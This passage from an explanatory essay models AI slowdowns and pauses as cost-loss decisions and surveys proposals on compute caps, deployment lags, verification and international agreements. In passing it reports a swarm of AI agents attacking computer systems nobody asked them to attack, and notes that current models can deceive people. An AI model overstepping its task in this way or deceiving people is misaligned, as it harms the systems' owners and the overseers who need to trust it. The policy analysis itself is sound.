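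|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 1 | 0.2 | 5% | – |
| Unilateral pause | 5 | 0.4 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Verified joint pause | 8 | 0.9 | 8.9% | 10% |

The government should slow down once the probability reaches 5 percent and switch to a joint pause at 10 percent. As long as a joint pause is available, a unilateral pause is never the best choice, because it beats the slowdown only above 20 percent, and the joint pause beats the unilateral one from 6 percent. If other countries refuse to join, the government should keep to the slowdown until the probability reaches 20 percent and then pause alone.

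At 9 percent, the expected expense is 9 for doing nothing, 8.9 for the joint pause, and 8.2 for the slowdown. The measure with the lowest cost per unit of protection, here the slowdown, is not always the best choice. At 15 percent, the slowdown leaves an expected expense of 13, compared with 9.5 for the joint pause.

One government cannot choose a joint pause by itself. Suppose it has an even chance of negotiating one and slows down if the talks fail. On average, this plan costs 4.5 and has an effectiveness of 0.55, so it costs less and protects more than the unilateral pause. Health economists call this extended dominance when they compare treatments. Even if catastrophe were certain, negotiating during a slowdown would be as good as pausing alone if the chance of a joint pause were about one in four. This assumes that pausing alone would not make a deal more likely, which some advocates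 of a pause dispute.

An effective measure with small drawbacks also raises the threshold for measures with larger ones. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research without delaying capability research. In the model, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent (e = 0.32), or from 25 to 14 percent (e = 0.44). Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

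The 12-month pause in Gan's main example costs 2 and has a threshold of 4.3 percent compared with doing nothing. But if moving computing power to safety research costs 1, the threshold for going further and pausing is about 7 percent, because the pause raises the effectiveness only from 0.32 to 0.47. If safety research also gets the computing power that the pause frees, the pause is worthwhile from 2.5 percent. Moving computing power without pausing is worthwhile only from 3.1 percent, so in that case it is never the best choice.

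### Combining leaks

A real pause would probably have several leaks at once. Suppose that the developers it binds account for 80 percent of the danger, that a quarter of this danger moves abroad, that a tenth of what is left continues in secret, and that half of the danger the pause really stops comes back when it ends. As with the steps of a flood warning, the shares that remain protected multiply:

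e = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27.

With a cost–loss ratio of 0.02, these leaks together raise the threshold from 2 to 7.4 percent. The worst of them alone would raise it only to 4 percent.

Multiplying is correct only if each factor is a share of the work still stopped after the earlier leaks. If half of the halted work moves abroad and the other half continues in secret, nothing has stopped, but multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 would give an effectiveness of 0.25. Leaks that are shares of the same total have to be added.

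The leaks may also depend on each other. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, so each averages 0.75. Their product averages 0.56 if they are independent, 0.625 if weak political support lowers both in the same cases, and 0.5 if one is low exactly when the other is high. Strict enforcement at home could produce this last pattern by driving more work abroad.

Negative factors make the product meaningless. If relocated work is more dangerous than the work it replaces, the factor for relocation might be −0.2. If a rush after the pause undoes more than the pause achieved, the factor for the rush might be −0.1. Their product is +0.02, so two harmful effects would appear to make the pause slightly useful. In such cases the only safe method is to add up the dangers directly.

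As with partial coverage, the product overstates effectiveness when the danger is large. At a 75 percent risk, e would be 0.15 instead of 0.27.

### What tightening a pause is worth

Raising any of the four factors by 0.1 makes the pause more effective, but the weakest factor gives the largest gain:

| Factor | Change | New effectiveness | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that does not return afterwards | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.324 | 6.2% |
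| Danger that does not move abroad | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.306 | 6.5% |
| Coverage | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.304 | 6.6% |
| Danger that does not continue in secret | 0.9 to 1 | 0.300 | 6.7% |

Raising one factor by 0.1 raises e by 0.1 times the product of the other three, so the gain is largest when the smallest factor is improved. The smallest factor also limits how much improving the others can help. If half the danger returns when the pause ends, e cannot exceed 0.5 even with perfect coverage and enforcement.

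Tightening a pause is worth up to

p × L × the gain in e.

At a 10 percent probability of catastrophe and L = 100, the improvement in the first row is worth up to 0.54 and the one in the last row up to 0.3. A government should compare each amount with the cost of that improvement, because the weakest factor may also be the hardest to improve.

The full amount applies only if the pause was already worthwhile. At a 5 percent probability, a pause with e = 0.27 averts an expected loss of 1.35 at a cost of 2, so a sensible government would not start it. Raising e to 0.5 averts another 1.15, but the first 0.65 only brings the pause to break-even, so the tightening is worth 0.5.

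Some improvements strengthen several measures at once. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that companies should start by regularly reporting how they use their computing power and letting outside auditors check the reports. Otherwise, a company could get around almost any restriction, even one that does not mention computing power, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. For example, it could get around a delay on using a new model internally.

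Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the reports would work. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each by whether it advances AI capabilities, and publish the totals. In their example, the company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. They admit that capability research is hard to define precisely, so some of it could still be counted as something else. But a government that has not yet decided between a slowdown and a pause could start on the reports now, because either policy would need them.

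### A year or two, or many years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI down without pausing training. In September, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He had changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

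Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide this time without the United States losing its lead. In 2023, when a pause was first widely discussed, Amodei thought researchers could have done little with the time, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from the models' failures. In the terms used here, Amodei expects e to rise quickly with each month of delay.

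The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". It calls a pause undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason is about effectiveness. The lost benefits are part of C, and the belief that AI can be built safely lowers p. The leak that Amodei fears most is therefore incomplete coverage, where the most dangerous developers are outside the pause. Anthropic takes the same view in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

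Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". A small lead in frontier models might matter little compared with manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. If this objection is right, developers outside a pause are still dangerous, but being Chinese does not make them more dangerous.

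The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how long a slowdown would need to last. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI.

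This disagreement, like the difference between Gan and Bostrom, depends on how productive safety research is. At the rate in Gan's main example, 8.3 percent a month, a two-year pause at the start has an effectiveness of 0.76. At 10 percent a year, the same pause has an effectiveness of 0.08, and even ten years would achieve only 0.36. Someone who believes the higher rate can reasonably think that a national slowdown is enough, but the lower rate would require either a very long agreement or faster safety research.

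### How much delay the milder measures buy

Amodei's main speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to build future models. Anthropic has said it will try 14 days. Lifland welcomes the idea but projects that it would buy only a few months, and Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of computing power would buy about a year:

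| Measure | Projected delay | Illustrative effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2 to 3 days | 0.003 |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | 0.04 |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | About a year | 0.47 |

The delays are rough estimates from the AI Futures Project's own modelling. The two waiting-period figures refer to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The projection for the longer one generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The last column also assumes that each month of delay counts as a month of pause at the start of Gan's main example.

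The real values would also depend on when the delay came. According to the AI Futures Project, a cap causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, whereas a rule restricting which models may do research slows the later stages more. The group values late delays more, but Gan's formula gives them less weight, so using the formula would produce a different ranking of the measures from the group's even if everyone agreed on how long each delay would be.

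A government could use both a compute cap and a deployment lag. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that a combination would be best if politics allowed it, because the cap works immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits. A combination is usually less effective than the sum of its parts. If one measure removes 20 percent of the danger and another removes 30 percent of whatever is left, together they remove 44 percent. The second measure adds 24 percentage points, compared with 30 if used alone, and its threshold should be based on the smaller figure.

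### Who decides when to slow down

Another way to pace AI is to let each company continue until it can no longer show that its next model is safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve dangerous models anyway.

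This warning also applies to the AI Futures Project's own preferred system. In August the project called a maximum risk level, enforced by outside assessors, its best guess at the ideal regime, but noted that it would take more preparation and could be hard to run competently. Its simpler proposals, such as a cap on computing power, are less precise, but they need less judgment and a company cannot satisfy them with a persuasive argument.

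Other critics object to letting companies choose the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every proposal in Amodei's September essay would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks have these supervisors only because governments require them. Without that requirement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and expects those earning a fraction of an Anthropic salary to eventually apply for a job there.

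Karpf doubts the protection, meaning the share of danger that would not continue in secret or under a lenient interpretation of the rules. Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection because they would make evaluators mandatory for every frontier company and let the government block dangerous training and releases. They do not solve the problem of pay. The redactions in METR's reports also show that evaluators can have good access and still be unable to tell the public much.

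Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the strategy behind the proposals. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", which makes this a bad trade-off. Mowshowitz and Amodei largely agree on China. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's view that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But an advantage large enough to allow a slowdown could also allow a short pause, so it supports Amodei's objection to a pause only if the pause is long.

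On feasibility, AI Impacts, a research group, notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all lead AI companies and have all warned of a huge risk, and asks what would stop them from agreeing on a mutual pause. One obstacle, according to Amodei's September essay, is that some useful forms of coordination face legal barriers and would need government support. Another is that China's leader would have to agree too. Still, some of the people who call a pause infeasible have unusual power to make it feasible. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. If several leading companies did slow down together, a voluntary measure would cover much more than Karpf's objection suggests.

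### An agreement that covers every country

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that even an agreement between the two countries would last only a couple of years unless they also stopped everyone else.

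Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and have inspectors monitor runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when the proposal was written, which implies an effectiveness close to 1 while the agreement holds. The leaks they fear most are countries that never join and secret government projects in countries that do.

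Limits on chips would not be enough by themselves, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without monitoring. The agreement therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence. Verifying this ban might be possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

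Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is less confident about this part. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that research on better methods is much harder to monitor than chips. As methods improve, any computing power that escapes the agreement can do more. If 2 percent escaped and hidden researchers kept improving methods threefold each year, as before, then after three years that 2 percent could do what 54 percent of the original computing power could do at the start, without any additional chips.

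Opponents also object to the agreement's drawbacks. Amodei mentions delayed benefits, and Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power and cede ground to authoritarian regimes. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead and that governments could misuse its controls. They reply that the current race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

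Timing may be a greater difficulty. Scher and colleagues intended their agreement to stop AI before it could automate much of its own research. They write that if such AI already exists, governments must also control how people use it, which would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. By September 2026, Amodei was saying that progress had accelerated mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. A pause that leaves existing models in use would therefore be leakier now than when Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal.

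The AI Futures Project would accept this agreement, which it calls Plan S, or its own Plan A. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Plan A as a US–China deal under which AI would progress at a pace closer to the historical one and reach superintelligence around 2040. Developers would publish their frontier research, and companies in several countries could reach similar capabilities. If the deal broke down, the new computing power built under it would be destroyed, for instance through kill switches that the rival controls. If the switches worked, this would reduce both the compute overhang and the reward for breaking the deal.

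### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several make the pause less effective or even dangerous:

- Badly designed rules produce paperwork and "safety theater" without reducing the real danger.
- The work continues underground, among less scrupulous developers or in less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security moves AI work from civilians to the military, with more destructive uses and less oversight.
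- An international agreement tempts some countries to cheat, or accusations of cheating lead to conflict.
- The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- A compute overhang builds up, or hardware and methods improve until dangerous AI runs on ordinary consumer computers.

Other effects add to the cost, C. A pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Enforcing it could require a powerful control apparatus and push society towards totalitarianism. A short moratorium could also become permanent, in which case the benefits of superintelligence would never arrive. For someone who accepts these claims, a cost of 2 on the illustrative scale would be much too low.

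The remaining five concern later decisions and the politics of AI. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. People who call for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. The campaign could also intensify competition between countries, radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to unite defensively and marginalise safety researchers. The last four can happen even if no pause begins, so they are costs of campaigning for a pause. The cost–loss table does not include these costs.

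An early pause could be a mistake if a false alarm makes a later pause less likely. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 5 percent and would cause a loss of 100, and a pause costs 2 and has an effectiveness of 0.47. The pause averts an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.47 × 100 = 2.35, for a net gain of 0.35. But there is a 95 percent chance that no catastrophe would have happened even without the pause. If such a false alarm lowers the chance of a later pause by 10 percentage points, and that later pause would have had a net value of 5, the expected harm is 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.475. This exceeds the gain of 0.35, so the early pause is a mistake even though it passes the usual test of averting more than it costs.

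The list gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the risks are also unlikely to occur together, such as a pause being mere paperwork and being the beginning of totalitarian control. Bostrom notes that even a failed campaign might increase funding for AI safety or make the world prepare more seriously. Many of the items describe poor design, which governments could partly avoid, for example by covering military work or setting the conditions for restarting in advance.

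### Does a leaky first pause lead to a tighter one?

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, mainly to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland would resume research only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down too. The project's August proposal would enforce a first pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The project treats this as a stopgap with known leaks, since companies could prepare training data in advance and people could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

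Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. On this view, the pause uses up the United States' lead, its main source of bargaining power, and leaves less time for caution afterwards. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of development as the risks change, though nobody has settled how that would work.

The ladder shows what each side has to believe. At a 15 percent probability of catastrophe, the slowdown has an expected expense of 13, the unilateral pause 14 and the joint pause 9.5. Suppose a government that only slows down has a 20 percent chance of reaching a joint pause. Its expected expense is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 12.3. The table gives the chance of a joint pause that a government would need in order to do equally well by pausing alone first. It assumes that a successful joint pause costs 8 in total either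 way, and that a failed attempt still costs 5:

| Effectiveness of pausing first if no deal follows | Chance of a deal needed at p = 15% | Chance of a deal needed at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (the unilateral pause works as expected) | 38% | 7% |
| 0.2 (part of its benefit is lost) | 63% | 38% |
| −0.1 (the lead is gone and the danger is greater) | 77% | 59% |

If the catastrophe is fairly likely and the unilateral pause works as expected, pausing first can be right even if it makes a deal less likely. With a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of a deal could fall from 20 to 7 percent before the slowdown became the better choice. But if a failed pause uses up the lead, pausing first is right only if a deal is more likely than not. The argument that a leaky pause makes a tighter one possible is therefore strongest for people who think a leaky pause would do some good by itself.

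Nobody has good evidence about how a pause would change the chance of a deal. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and they note that arms control agreements have often developed in stages. This history supports small first steps more clearly than it supports an immediate pause. A unilateral pause might convince China that the United States takes the danger seriously. But if China expected American companies to resume as soon as their lead was gone, it could prolong the talks until then.

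Researchers also disagree about how fast a pause would use up the lead. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from and less advanced methods to steal. Gan's two-country model includes this effect, so a six-month lead lasts twelve months in it. Scher and colleagues expect only six. A two-month pause would use a third of the lead on their estimate, or a sixth on Gan's. Both estimates leave some time for the slow restart that Lifland wants if the talks fail.

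A government could also take steps that improve a later pause without giving up any of its lead. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", which means creating the ability to stop in case stronger evidence shows that it is necessary. For example, verified reports on computing power would make a later pause harder to evade, and Larsen and Dean expect that a tested reporting system would also make new rules quicker to write. But reports alone do not stop AI development, and the longer a government waits to pause, the more chips and capable models there will be to control.
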